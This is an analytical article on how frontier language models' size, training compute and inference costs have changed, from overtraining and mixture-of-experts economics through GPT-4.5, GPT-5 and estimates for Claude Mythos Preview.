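Overtraining a smaller model is also an alternative to training model B. According to the corrected formula, a model of A's size trained on 25 trillion tokens would match B's loss. Training it would take 23 percent more compute than training B, but running it would take only a tenth as much compute per token. After 1.6 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model would have used less compute in total, including training. At about 250 training tokens per parameter, it might need somewhat more data than the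 formula implies, but for a busy service the extra training compute would be small compared with the compute saved in use.

Model C is harder to replace with a smaller model. The limited size of a 100-billion-parameter model alone adds 0.072 to its loss, while C's limited size and limited data together add only 0.061, so no amount of data would let the smaller model match C. A 500-billion-parameter model could match it, but would need 55 trillion training tokens. Greater size is therefore most useful to a developer that has already trained smaller models on nearly all the good text it can get.

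### Many attempts by a small model

A smaller model also lets a developer make more attempts at the same problem for the same money. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, included this in the choice of model size. If a model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With a fixed inference budget, a model a tenth as large can make ten times as many attempts. If the large model solves a problem half the time with one attempt, the small model can match it with ten attempts that each succeed 6.7 percent of the time.

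Roberts and colleagues fitted two scaling laws to 106 models, one predicting loss and the other predicting the success rate over several attempts. They then compared models with equal budgets for both training and inference. According to both laws, the best models were much smaller and trained on far more data than the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The team trained such models and found that they outperformed models with the usual ratio. These overtrained models still did better after further training on example answers, although they were harder to improve in this way.

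This is good evidence about small models on simple tasks. All 106 models had fewer than a billion parameters, and the team chose tasks easy enough for them, so its forecasts for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP are long extrapolations. The measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right, so the gain only helps users who can tell which attempt is right. A programmer can run tests to find which of ten versions of a program works, but a person with ten different legal opinions may be no better off than with one.

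Repeated attempts also don't help on a problem that the small model never solves, because if p is zero, the chance of success is zero for any k. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) note in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* that earlier language models wrote so poorly that compute was better spent on improving their answers than on producing more of them. The same may still be true for the hardest problems, and customers would pay most for a larger model that could solve them.

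### How mixture of experts changes the choice

So far, a larger model has meant more arithmetic for every token. A mixture-of-experts model avoids this when only its total parameters grow.

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, varied model size and sparsity at fixed training compute. Loss fell steadily as the models became sparser. The best models had more total parameters but fewer active ones, so they could train on more tokens for the same compute. When the team also fixed the total number of parameters, loss was lowest at an intermediate sparsity, which was higher for larger models. A small model that is too sparse does too little computation on each token.

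Sparse and dense models with the same loss scored about the same on tests of language understanding, common sense and world knowledge, but the sparser models scored worse on reading comprehension. Abnar and colleagues suspect that such tasks need more computation per token, and found that sparse models gained more than dense ones from writing out their reasoning. A developer that increases total parameters without increasing computation per token may therefore get less improvement on reasoning than the fall in loss suggests.

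Real clusters also limit sparsity. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026), which reports experiments at Amazon, again found that the lowest loss for a fixed number of FLOP came from the sparsest models in its range, with about 67 total parameters for each active one. But very sparse models use chips inefficiently, because the chips spend more of their time moving data. Designs with more than about 25x sparsity could not complete the planned training in five days on four servers of Nvidia B200 chips. The best design for that cluster was less sparse, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest one, a difference equal to three-quarters of the predicted gain from model A to model B.

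Sarkar and colleagues studied only training. When a mixture-of-experts model writes output, the saving depends on the number of users. Each token needs only a few experts (the parts that a token can pass through), but different users' tokens need different ones. Erdil estimates the share of experts that the chips must read in one pass as

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b

where s is the sparsity of the experts and b is the batch size. At 8x sparsity, a single user needs an eighth of the experts, 8 users need about two-thirds and 32 users need nearly all of them. A busy service therefore reads almost the whole model on every pass, just as it would with a dense model of the same total size.

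If a developer keeps model A's 100 billion active parameters but raises the total to a trillion, the arithmetic per token stays the same while the amount of memory read grows tenfold, so the break-even batch rises from 300 users to 3,000. With only 300 users, an output token costs about ten times as much as with the dense model A. With 3,000 users, it costs about the same, ignoring stored contexts and delays. But if each of the 3,000 users has a context of 10,000 tokens, stored at DeepSeek's 60 kilobytes per token, the contexts take up 1.8 terabytes on top of the 1 terabyte of parameters. The operator then needs at least 35 H100s, or five servers.

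Spreading experts over many chips requires much less communication than splitting every layer of a dense model, which makes large setups practical. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, so it needs about an eleventh as much arithmetic per token as the 8-bit Llama. In Erdil's model, DeepSeek-V3 runs on 54 H100s and costs $1.10 per million output tokens, only 16 percent less than the Llama, but it is almost twice as fast. Mixture of experts makes a large model affordable mainly for a company with many users and many well-connected chips.

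### The evidence that frontier models shrank

OpenAI's largest model had 117 million parameters in GPT-1 and 175 billion in GPT-3 two years later. GPT-4 followed in March 2023, about ten times larger than GPT-3. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, calculated that on this trend, the largest models at the end of 2024 should have been about four times the size of GPT-4. He concluded instead that the leading models had become much smaller than GPT-4:

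| Model | Price per million output tokens | Tokens per second | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | $60 | – | 1.8 trillion (unofficial) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | $30 | up to 55 | no estimate |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | $10 | 100–150 | about 200 billion (Erdil's estimate) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $15 | about 60 | about 400 billion (Erdil's estimate) |

To estimate the size of GPT-4o, Erdil calculated how fast and how cheaply Nvidia H200 chips could run smaller versions of GPT-4. He then compared the results with GPT-4o's speed and price, allowing for a profit margin. The best match was a model one-eighth the size of GPT-4, though he warned that this estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

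The evidence of being smaller than GPT-4 is much stronger for GPT-4o than for Sonnet. In Erdil's 2025 model, GPT-4 cannot exceed 106 tokens per second on H100s at any price. GPT-4o ran at least that fast and cost a sixth as much as GPT-4, which better chips and lower profit margins are unlikely to explain on their own. Sonnet ran at about 60 tokens per second. In Erdil's model, GPT-4 could run at that speed for $4.53 per million tokens, so Anthropic could have sold a model of GPT-4's size for $15 and still made a profit. Erdil's lower estimate of Sonnet's size assumes that Anthropic's margin was large, and also relies on Sonnet's speed holding up well with long contexts.

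Open models show that a developer could match GPT-4 with a tenth of its total parameters or fewer. By the end of 2024, Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion parameters, and Llama 3.3, with 70 billion, scored higher than the original GPT-4 on an index of many benchmarks. These results do not reveal the size of any closed model.

All this evidence concerns the models that companies sold. Erdil thinks GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were probably distilled from larger models. If so, developers were still training large models but using them to improve smaller ones, and a company's largest model may have been much bigger than its prices suggested.

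### Why it happened

Erdil gives four main reasons: the growth in demand, the change in scaling laws, longer reasoning and synthetic training data.

Growth in demand is the explanation for overtraining that best fits the arithmetic. By Epoch AI's estimates, OpenAI spent more than three times as much on inference in 2024 as on the final training runs of its released models. With such heavy use, the savings from running a smaller model soon exceed the cost of its extra training. Meta trained Llama 2 70B on 2 trillion tokens and Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion, increasing training compute more than sevenfold without making the model larger. Some of this incentive existed earlier, since inference accounted for 60 percent of Google's energy use for machine learning between 2019 and 2021, according to figures collected by Ellis-Mohr and colleagues.

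The change from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's scaling laws also led developers to train smaller models on more data for the same compute. But Hoffmann's paper came out a year before GPT-4, so OpenAI may have already applied it to GPT-4. Growth in demand therefore probably explains more of the fall in size after GPT-4 than the change in scaling laws does.

Longer reasoning made speed more valuable. Companies used to consider about 10 tokens per second fast enough, because that is roughly as fast as people read. But if a model writes ten hidden reasoning tokens for every token the user sees, then at 61 tokens per second the user sees fewer than six per second. A smaller model is faster and can also do more reasoning for the same money.

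Synthetic data gave developers another way to use training compute without adding parameters. They can have a model generate and select training text, which increases the compute used per training token. Erdil considered this a reason for smaller models but did not estimate how much it contributed.

### Erdil's forecast

Erdil did not expect models to keep shrinking, because developers could switch to Hoffmann's scaling laws only once and he thought demand would grow more slowly than it had after GPT-4's release. Better chips would also make larger models cheaper to run. He expected larger models to gain more from a growing inference budget, because small ones lose track of long tasks and miss complex patterns. Roberts and colleagues later found a conflicting result for repeated attempts, but they tested short, simple tasks, while Erdil was concerned with long, difficult ones.

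In December 2024 he gave an 80 percent chance that most next-generation models, which he expected in the first half of 2025, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He gave a 60 percent chance that frontier models would then grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

He expected slower growth because of the price customers would pay. He estimated that a model with about 100 trillion parameters could already run at 10 to 20 tokens per second for $3,000 per million output tokens. That is $108 to $216 an hour, close to the cost of hiring a person. He thought most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that reasoned for longer.

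Because frontier models had shrunk, a developer could make a model much larger than its predecessor without exceeding the size of earlier models. If GPT-4o had 200 billion parameters, going back to GPT-4's 1.8 trillion would make the model nine times larger. In February 2025, OpenAI tested the market for a larger model with GPT-4.5, which it priced at $150 per million output tokens, 15 times the price of GPT-4o.

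## 2025: GPT-4.5 and the turn away from larger models

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (OpenAI, 2025) presents it as the company's largest and best model for chat, but warns that it costs too much to replace GPT-4o and that OpenAI might stop selling it to developers. The first version of the *GPT-4.5 System Card* (OpenAI, 2025), which reports on safety tests, describes the model as "not a frontier model". OpenAI dropped that line from a later version, according to the Interconnects newsletter post *GPT-4.5*.

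### How much compute it took

OpenAI did not publish the model's size or training compute. The usual figure of ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute comes from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher who had early access and whose notes appear in Willison's *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5* (2025). The phrase "more than 10x" in the system card refers to computational efficiency, not pretraining compute. Lockwood quotes an April 2025 OpenAI video that supports Karpathy's figure. In it, staff describe aiming for "another 10x jump" and explain that each whole version number stands for a hundredfold increase, which makes half a version a tenfold increase.

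Converting this to FLOP requires an estimate of GPT-4's compute. The blogger tmychow estimated it at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, using three methods: from a reported 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion tokens, from a reported 25,000 chips running for three months, and from GPT-3's compute times a hundred. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI worked from the hardware, estimating that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, probably from May to September 2024.

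| Method | GPT-4.5's training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Ten times tmychow's estimate for GPT-4 | 2.5 × 10²⁶ |
| Epoch AI's ranges for chips and days, assuming 40 percent utilization | 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶ |
| Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.4 × 10²⁵ |

The first two figures agree well. Epoch AI labels the third as low-precision, and it derived at least some of the figures in that list from benchmark scores. If it did so for GPT-4.5, the third figure is low only because the model scored lower than its hardware would suggest.

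GPT-4.5's size is even less certain. Interconnects assumed that OpenAI had used five times GPT-4's parameters and twice its data, and made a very rough guess of 5 to 7 trillion total parameters, with about 600 billion active.

GPT-4.5 was a large step up from GPT-4o, whose training compute Epoch AI estimates at 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But it was not early by the industry's standard. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold increase takes 17 months, and GPT-4.5 came out 23 months after GPT-4.

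### A run that strained OpenAI's systems

No single cluster had enough chips, so OpenAI spread the run over several. In the video that Lockwood quotes, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, says that the company could not have trained GPT-4.5 with the software it had used for GPT-4. The run began well below its expected speed. At one point the projected time to completion was around two years, but it fell as engineers fixed faults during training. One bug caused a crash only once every hundred or thousand steps, which made it easy to ignore and hard to find. These problems appeared even though OpenAI had done several very large test runs beforehand.

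The staff also said that OpenAI had been limited mostly by compute up to GPT-4, but that with GPT-4.5 it was limited by some kinds of data. When data is short, extra compute improves a model less, as with model B.

### What customers got

GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Its input price was 30 times that of GPT-4o, partly because GPT-4o had become so cheap. GPT-4 had launched at $30 for input and $60 for output, or $60 and $120 for the longer-context version.

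GPT-4.5 was also slow. When Willison had it summarize an online discussion, it took 154 seconds to produce 1,225 tokens and cost $2.11. That is about 8 tokens a second, including the time to read the prompt, while GPT-4o produced 100 to 150. This was one test on launch day, when demand may have been unusually high.

In April, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API* compared GPT-4.5 with other OpenAI models. These are the scores in percent, with the SimpleQA figures taken from the launch post. Of the five models, only o1 and o3-mini are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

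| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4.1 | o1 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, factual recall | 38.2 | 62.5 | – | 47 | 15 |
| MMLU, exam questions | 85.7 | 90.8 | 90.2 | 91.8 | 86.9 |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 46.0 | 69.5 | 66.3 | 75.7 | 77.2 |
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 13.1 | 36.7 | 48.1 | 74.3 | 87.3 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairing real software | 33.2 | 38.0 | 54.6 | 41.0 | 49.3 |
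| Aider polyglot, editing code | 18.2 | 44.9 | 52.9 | 61.7 | 60.4 |
| OpenAI's internal test of hard instructions | 29.2 | 54.0 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 50.0 |

Some of these scores depend on the test setup. GPT-4o's GPQA score rises from 46 to about 54 percent with a different method of extracting its answers, and OpenAI had reported a score of 61 percent for o3-mini on SWE-bench Verified two months earlier.

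GPT-4.5 scored higher than GPT-4o in every area tested, with the largest gains on hard instructions, code editing and factual recall. The gain in recall is expected from a larger model, which has more parameters to store facts in. OpenAI's testers also preferred its answers to GPT-4o's 57 to 63 percent of the time, depending on the type of question. In Karpathy's informal public poll, however, GPT-4o won four rounds out of five.

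On April 14, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-4.5 from its developer API three months later. GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many tasks for $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. A spokesperson quoted by Techzine added that OpenAI wanted to prioritize building future models. Paying ChatGPT users kept access for the time being.

### Did ten times the compute buy too little?

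Many people concluded that it did. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, made this case in a public discussion of his work on scaling. He argued that GPT-4 had so far outdone GPT-3.5 that researchers needed new benchmarks to measure it, while the step to GPT-4.5 amounted to climbing about half of one benchmark. He also pointed out that OpenAI did little to promote GPT-4.5, its most expensive model, and soon shelved it.

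Ord thought loss had probably kept falling as the scaling laws predicted, but that the fall had become less useful. A model trained on an endless supply of nursery rhymes, for example, would keep getting better at predicting them without becoming much more capable. GPT-4 had already learned from most of the best text, so the remaining text might be less valuable.

The scaling laws had predicted only a small fall in loss. The corrected formula of Besiroglu and colleagues gives a loss of 1.901 for a model with GPT-4's reported 280 billion active parameters and 13 trillion training tokens. With five times the parameters and twice the data, the loss falls to 1.872, a drop of 1.5 percent. These figures are rough because the formula was fitted to dense models. The drop of 0.029 is close to the 0.026 difference between Gopher and Chinchilla, and Chinchilla scored 8 points higher than Gopher on MMLU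 and 11 points higher on BIG-bench. GPT-4.5's gains over GPT-4o were at least as large on many tests.

The opposing view is that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by about as much as expected. tmychow fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models, which used similar methods because Meta released them within eight months of each other. GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded the scores this trend predicted for its compute. On this view, GPT-4.5 disappointed people because two years of intermediate models had already given them much of the improvement. Karpathy also remembers GPT-4 differently from Ord. He recalled a hackathon where people struggled to find prompts on which GPT-4 was clearly better than GPT-3.5, and he had the same experience with GPT-4.5, which he found a little better at everything.

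A critic of Ord's added that GPT-4.5 scored ten times as high as GPT-4 on SWE-bench. That comparison proves less than it seems, because SWE-bench scores depend heavily on the tools and prompts a model gets, which had improved since 2023.

Comparing GPT-4.5 with the original GPT-4 also credits size with gains that came from better methods. tmychow assumes that methods improve fourfold a year, or 16-fold over two years, while compute increased tenfold. On that assumption, compute accounts for less than half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. The comparison with GPT-4o isolates size better, because both models' training data ends in October 2023, but it may understate the gain from size. Interconnects suspects that OpenAI had used GPT-4.5 to train the newer versions of GPT-4o, which would have given the smaller model some of the benefit of the larger one.

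Defenders of GPT-4.5 also considered it unfair to compare it with rivals that had been trained to reason. In mathematics they have a point. Reasoning models scored two or more times as high on AIME, and a larger model without that training had little chance of matching them. In coding the excuse is weaker:

- GPT-4.1, also without reasoning, scored 17 points higher on SWE-bench Verified.
- Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60 percent on Aider's test with its extended reasoning switched off, and 65 percent with it on. GPT-4.5 scored 45 percent and DeepSeek V3 48 percent, according to Willison.
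- On SWE-bench Verified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 62.3 percent, as Neowin's *OpenAI announces GPT-4.5, its largest and most knowledgeable model yet* reports.

Anthropic told Interconnects that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, perhaps a tenth of what GPT-4.5 cost. These rivals may still have benefited from reinforcement learning on code, even when they answered without a long chain of thought. Their lead would then be due to post-training, which GPT-4.5 lacked, rather than size. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he thinks OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than an even earlier Claude Sonnet, and saw this as a disaster.

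Ten times the compute improved the model by roughly the expected amount, with the largest gains in knowledge and in following instructions. But the improvement was too small to justify the price when cheaper methods brought larger gains in the areas that customers paid most for. tmychow puts o3-mini's price per token at about a fiftieth of GPT-4.5's, and o3-mini more than doubled GPT-4.5's score in mathematics.

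### Why OpenAI did not simply teach the larger model to reason

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without the reasoning training that had produced o1, although adding it was the obvious remedy. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released a year later, did have reasoning training.

Reinforcement learning requires the model to write huge numbers of attempts, and a large model writes slowly. At the 8 tokens a second that Willison saw, an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes 21 minutes. At GPT-4o's speed it takes less than two. A developer can generate many attempts at once, but it must wait for the results before it updates the model and starts the next round. A thousand such rounds would take about two weeks with GPT-4.5 and about a day with GPT-4o. (OpenAI could run the model faster for its own use, at a higher cost per token.)

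Compute costs also grow with model size. At 10N FLOP per token, a trillion tokens of attempts take 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with 600 billion active parameters. At $2 per chip-hour and 10 percent utilization, that costs $33 million. The same number of tokens would cost $3.3 million for a model with 60 billion active parameters, the lowest rumored figure Interconnects had heard for GPT-4o. The techniques were also new in early 2025, so a developer had to pay for many failed experiments before a successful run, and ten experiments on the small model cost as much as one on the large model.

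### What reinforcement learning and longer reasoning buy

If reinforcement learning improves a model enough for the compute it uses, a developer can do without a larger model. In October 2025, Ord tried to measure this improvement from charts that OpenAI had published with its reasoning models. On the AIME mathematics test, o1's accuracy rose from about 20 to 80 percent when it used 100 times as much compute to reason. When OpenAI instead used 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning, accuracy rose only from about 33 to 66 percent. Ten times as much reinforcement learning compute therefore raised accuracy about as much as reasoning for three times as long. Ord found the same ratio between o1 and o3, and between o3 and GPT-5, if each model used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as the one before.

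He then compared both with pretraining. Earlier estimates suggest that a model must do about 1,000 times as much computation per answer to match the benefit of 100 times the training compute. Combined with the first result, this gives a rough rate of exchange:

100x pretraining ≈ 1,000x reasoning ≈ 1,000,000x reinforcement learning

This is partly because pretraining gives the model something to learn from at every token, whereas an attempt thousands of tokens long may reveal only whether the answer was right.

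Reinforcement learning was nevertheless inexpensive to scale up at first, because developers had used so little of it. If it takes 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost by only 9 percent. Once it takes as much as pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes the total cost 5.5 times larger. xAI had apparently reached that point with Grok 4, judging by a chart it showed at the model's launch in July 2025. Ord concluded that developers had nearly run out of inexpensive gains from reinforcement learning and that further progress would come mainly from longer reasoning, which the operator must pay for with every answer.

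A short calculation shows what these rates imply for a developer dividing its training compute. Suppose a model's score rises by p points for every tenfold increase in pretraining compute P, and by r points for every tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute R, and that the gains simply add up. Moving compute from one to the other stops helping when

r/R = p/P, or R/P = r/p

By Ord's rates, r is a third of p, so reinforcement learning should get a quarter of all training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that tripling post-training compute had become at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, which would justify raising that share to at least half.

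By both estimates, developers in late 2024 had good reason to leave model size unchanged until post-training caught up. When post-training used 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, an extra FLOP of post-training was worth about 33 FLOP of pretraining by Ord's rates and 100 or more by Epoch's. Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former chief research officer, described the situation in terms similar to those Transformer quoted, saying that pretraining was waiting for reasoning to catch up.

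Critics raised several objections to Ord's figures. His evidence comes mostly from one mathematics test. OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the o1 chart, and xAI's chart has no numbers either. Critics also cited a 2025 study by Khatri and colleagues, in which simple reinforcement learning methods plateaued but a more careful one improved predictably with compute. This counters the claim that reinforcement learning must stall, though predictable gains can still require a lot of compute. Others expected secret or future methods to be far more efficient, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

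A more important objection for the choice of model size is that the gains from size and from post-training may not be independent. Research that the critics cited, and Interconnects' reading of DeepSeek's results, suggest that larger models learn more from the same amount of reinforcement learning. If so, a developer that neglects size would eventually get less from post-training too.

### GPT-5's smaller training run

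OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. Epoch AI considers it very likely that GPT-5 was the first whole-numbered GPT model to use less training compute than its immediate predecessor, though OpenAI has not given figures for either model.

According to Epoch, the new post-training methods could replace about nine-tenths of the pretraining. A developer that would have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training. These amounts are illustrative, and Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 cost a little under $500 million. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate and varies between benchmarks.

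This explains how OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't keep adding post-training until GPT-5's total compute matched GPT-4.5's. Epoch argues that OpenAI didn't have enough time, experiments or problems for the model to train on. Time was short because Anthropic's models were ahead in coding and customers had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. GPT-4.5 had probably begun as an attempt to build it. Epoch gives less weight to the cost of running a large model, because OpenAI could have distilled one into a smaller and cheaper version.

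Developing GPT-5 probably took more compute overall, even though its final training run was smaller. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was projected to grow by about 80 percent in 2025, to $9 billion.

OpenAI also lacked the chips to train GPT-5 with a hundred times GPT-4's compute, the increase its name implied. That would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or about 800,000 H100s running for three months at 40 percent utilization. Josh You estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips at the start of 2025. Even a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed about 320,000 of them by the same arithmetic, leaving too few for customers and experiments. You told Transformer that tying up half the company's chips would have been "pretty irresponsible".

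### The forecast for GPT-6

Epoch AI expected the turn away from larger training runs to be brief. It cites one estimate that post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1 percent of pretraining compute would match it in eight months, and could then grow no faster than the whole training budget. Companies also kept building data centers. Epoch therefore forecast in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, unless developers ran short of good text or of problems for reinforcement learning.

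tmychow had predicted the same return for commercial reasons. Reinforcement learning has to cover each kind of work separately and can make a model worse at others, while pretraining improves many skills at once. Long reasoning also becomes expensive when many people use it. At GPT-4.5's launch prices, a larger model pays for itself if it needs less than a fifteenth as many output tokens as GPT-4o to solve a problem.

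You was more cautious and expected no pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027. The two forecasts are compatible, since 10²⁷ FLOP is four times the central estimate for GPT-4.5, and GPT-6 could use an amount of compute between the two. But growth at the old fivefold rate from GPT-4.5 would have reached 10²⁷ FLOP around the end of 2025, so You's forecast implies a delay of at least a year.

OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Testing Epoch's forecast requires evidence about the model's training run, such as the number of chips and how long they ran. Benchmark scores are not enough, because GPT-5 had already outperformed its predecessor with less training compute.

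## Spring 2026: how large a gain Claude Mythos Preview showed

On April 7, 2026, thirteen months after OpenAI released GPT-4.5, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a "striking leap" in scores over Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, and places the gains above Anthropic's previous trend. Anthropic has not said how large the model is, so it is harder to establish whether an increase in size caused the gains.

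### Access and price

Anthropic did not put the model on general sale, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, that use the model for defensive security work. More than 40 other organizations have access.

Claude Mythos Preview costs $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Opus 4.6. Anthropic set aside $100 million in credits for participants. The credits would buy at most 800 billion output tokens, less than the busy service in the earlier examples handles in a day.

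The price is weak evidence of what the model costs to run, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't state that cost. Some observers thought Anthropic set the price mainly to stop partners from wasting scarce capacity, since the credits covered much of the bill. Others thought it was close to a normal commercial price. In June, Anthropic priced the successor, Mythos 5, at $10 and $50. The price is also weak evidence of the model's size, because increasing only the total parameters of a mixture-of-experts model adds little to its cost per token if the servers are large enough.

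### Estimates of compute and size

The system card describes the sources of the training data and mentions "substantial" post-training, but gives no parameter count or training compute. Leaked information placed the model in a new tier called Capybara, larger and more capable than the Opus models. The widely repeated figure of 10 trillion parameters is unconfirmed.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, and Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware, each estimated the training compute from the chips that Anthropic could have used:

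| | Greenblatt | Nesov |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | about 167,000 Amazon Trainium 2 | 300,000 Trainium 2, or 200,000 H100s |
| Combined peak speed, 8-bit | 2.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second |
| Utilization | 30% | 40% |
| Length of the run | 3 months | 3 months |
| Training compute | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

Greenblatt started from the roughly 500,000 chips in Amazon's Rainier data center in November 2025 and assumed that Anthropic used a third of them. He lowered his estimate from an initial guess of 10²⁷ FLOP. Nesov started from electricity, and estimated that each leading AI company had one to two gigawatts of computing capacity in late 2025 and that the run used 300 megawatts. Neither knows how many chips Anthropic used or for how long, so the true figure could easily lie outside both estimates.

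At $2 per chip-hour, running 200,000 H100s for three months would cost about $860 million. That amount of compute would not be unusual for the date. If training compute grew fivefold a year from the central estimate for GPT-4.5, 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, it would reach 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by April 2026. Nesov's estimate is close to that trend, and Greenblatt's is about eight months behind it. Mythos Preview may therefore have been a big step for Anthropic without being ahead of the industry's trend in compute.

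Nesov bases his parameter estimate on his compute estimate. He thinks that about 120 training tokens per active parameter may be the best ratio for a modestly sparse mixture-of-experts model, compared with the usual 20 for a dense one. With 10²⁷ FLOP, the 6ND formula gives 1.2 trillion active parameters and about 140 trillion training tokens. At 8x sparsity, the model would have close to 10 trillion total parameters. He suspects that Anthropic chose fewer active parameters, perhaps 800 billion, to make input tokens cheaper.

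He also considered which servers would run the model. His rule of thumb is that parameters should fill at most half of a server's memory, leaving the rest for users' stored contexts. One of Amazon's larger Trainium 2 servers has 6 terabytes of memory, enough under this rule for 3 trillion parameters at one byte each, and Nesov took this as the likely size of Opus 4. Google's newest chips connect in groups with far more memory than a 10-trillion-parameter model needs, so the hardware could run a model that size but isn't evidence that Mythos Preview is that large. Elon Musk has put Opus at about 5 trillion parameters. Even if the 10 trillion figure is right, Mythos Preview may have been only two to three times the size of the Opus models.

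Effective compute matters more than size for the gain in capability. Nesov estimates that recent Opus models took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and have 4x sparsity, while Mythos 5 took 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 4.3 times as much, and has 8x sparsity. He counts each doubling of sparsity as a further 1.4x gain, which brings the total gain in effective compute to about sixfold. This estimate applies to Mythos Preview only if its pretraining was similar to that of Mythos 5.

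### Scores compared with Opus and with rivals

The gain over Anthropic's previous model was often much larger than the lead over the industry's best. be7a's Hacker News thread *System Card* (2026) includes a reader's copy of the card's results, in percent:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro, repairing real software | 53.4 | 57.7 | 54.2 | 77.8 |
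| Terminal-Bench 2.0, tasks on a command line | 65.4 | 75.1 | 68.5 | 82.0 |
| USAMO 2026, olympiad mathematics | 42.3 | 95.2 | 74.4 | 97.6 |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 91.3 | 92.8 | 94.3 | 94.5 |

In olympiad mathematics, Mythos Preview scored 55 points higher than Opus 4.6 but only 2 points higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.4, so most of the gain closed Anthropic's gap with a rival. On SWE-bench Pro, the three older models had similar scores, and Mythos Preview scored 20 points higher than the best of them.

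R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) counted 18 comparisons in the card. Mythos Preview led the best listed competitor in 17 of them, by a median of 13.1 points. Anthropic ran the tests on its own model and chose which ones to publish, and nobody had independently verified the figures.

One outside test avoided some of these problems because it used an unpublished machine learning task. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the task creators' five key insights, and Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. They also saw overconfident conclusions and poor judgment about which ideas were good, and warned that the task was unusually easy to check.

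### Anthropic's index and its two slopes

Anthropic compared the gain with earlier progress using the AECI, its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which covers about 300 models. It kept each model's best configuration and dropped any model that did not set a new company record. It then fitted one straight line to the remaining scores before a breakpoint and another to those after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one.

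Anthropic tried three breakpoints, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. These two gave the lowest and highest ratios:

| Breakpoint | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The higher ratio depends on only two models, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, released two months apart. Greenblatt measured distances on Anthropic's chart and placed the models at about 152.6 and 161.0. A rise of 8.4 points between the release dates is 50 points a year, a ratio of 3.2. The same readings would give 67 points a year if the models were about 45 days apart. Anthropic may have dated them differently, or the readings may be slightly off, but a shift of two weeks changes the ratio by a third. Because the slope is so sensitive to dates, it cannot show that Anthropic's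 progress had become permanently faster, and Anthropic said it did not know whether the trend would continue.

The model's height above the old line is a steadier measure. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, it fitted a line through its eight record-setting models up to Opus 4.6. The line rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, which puts the model about five months ahead of the trend.

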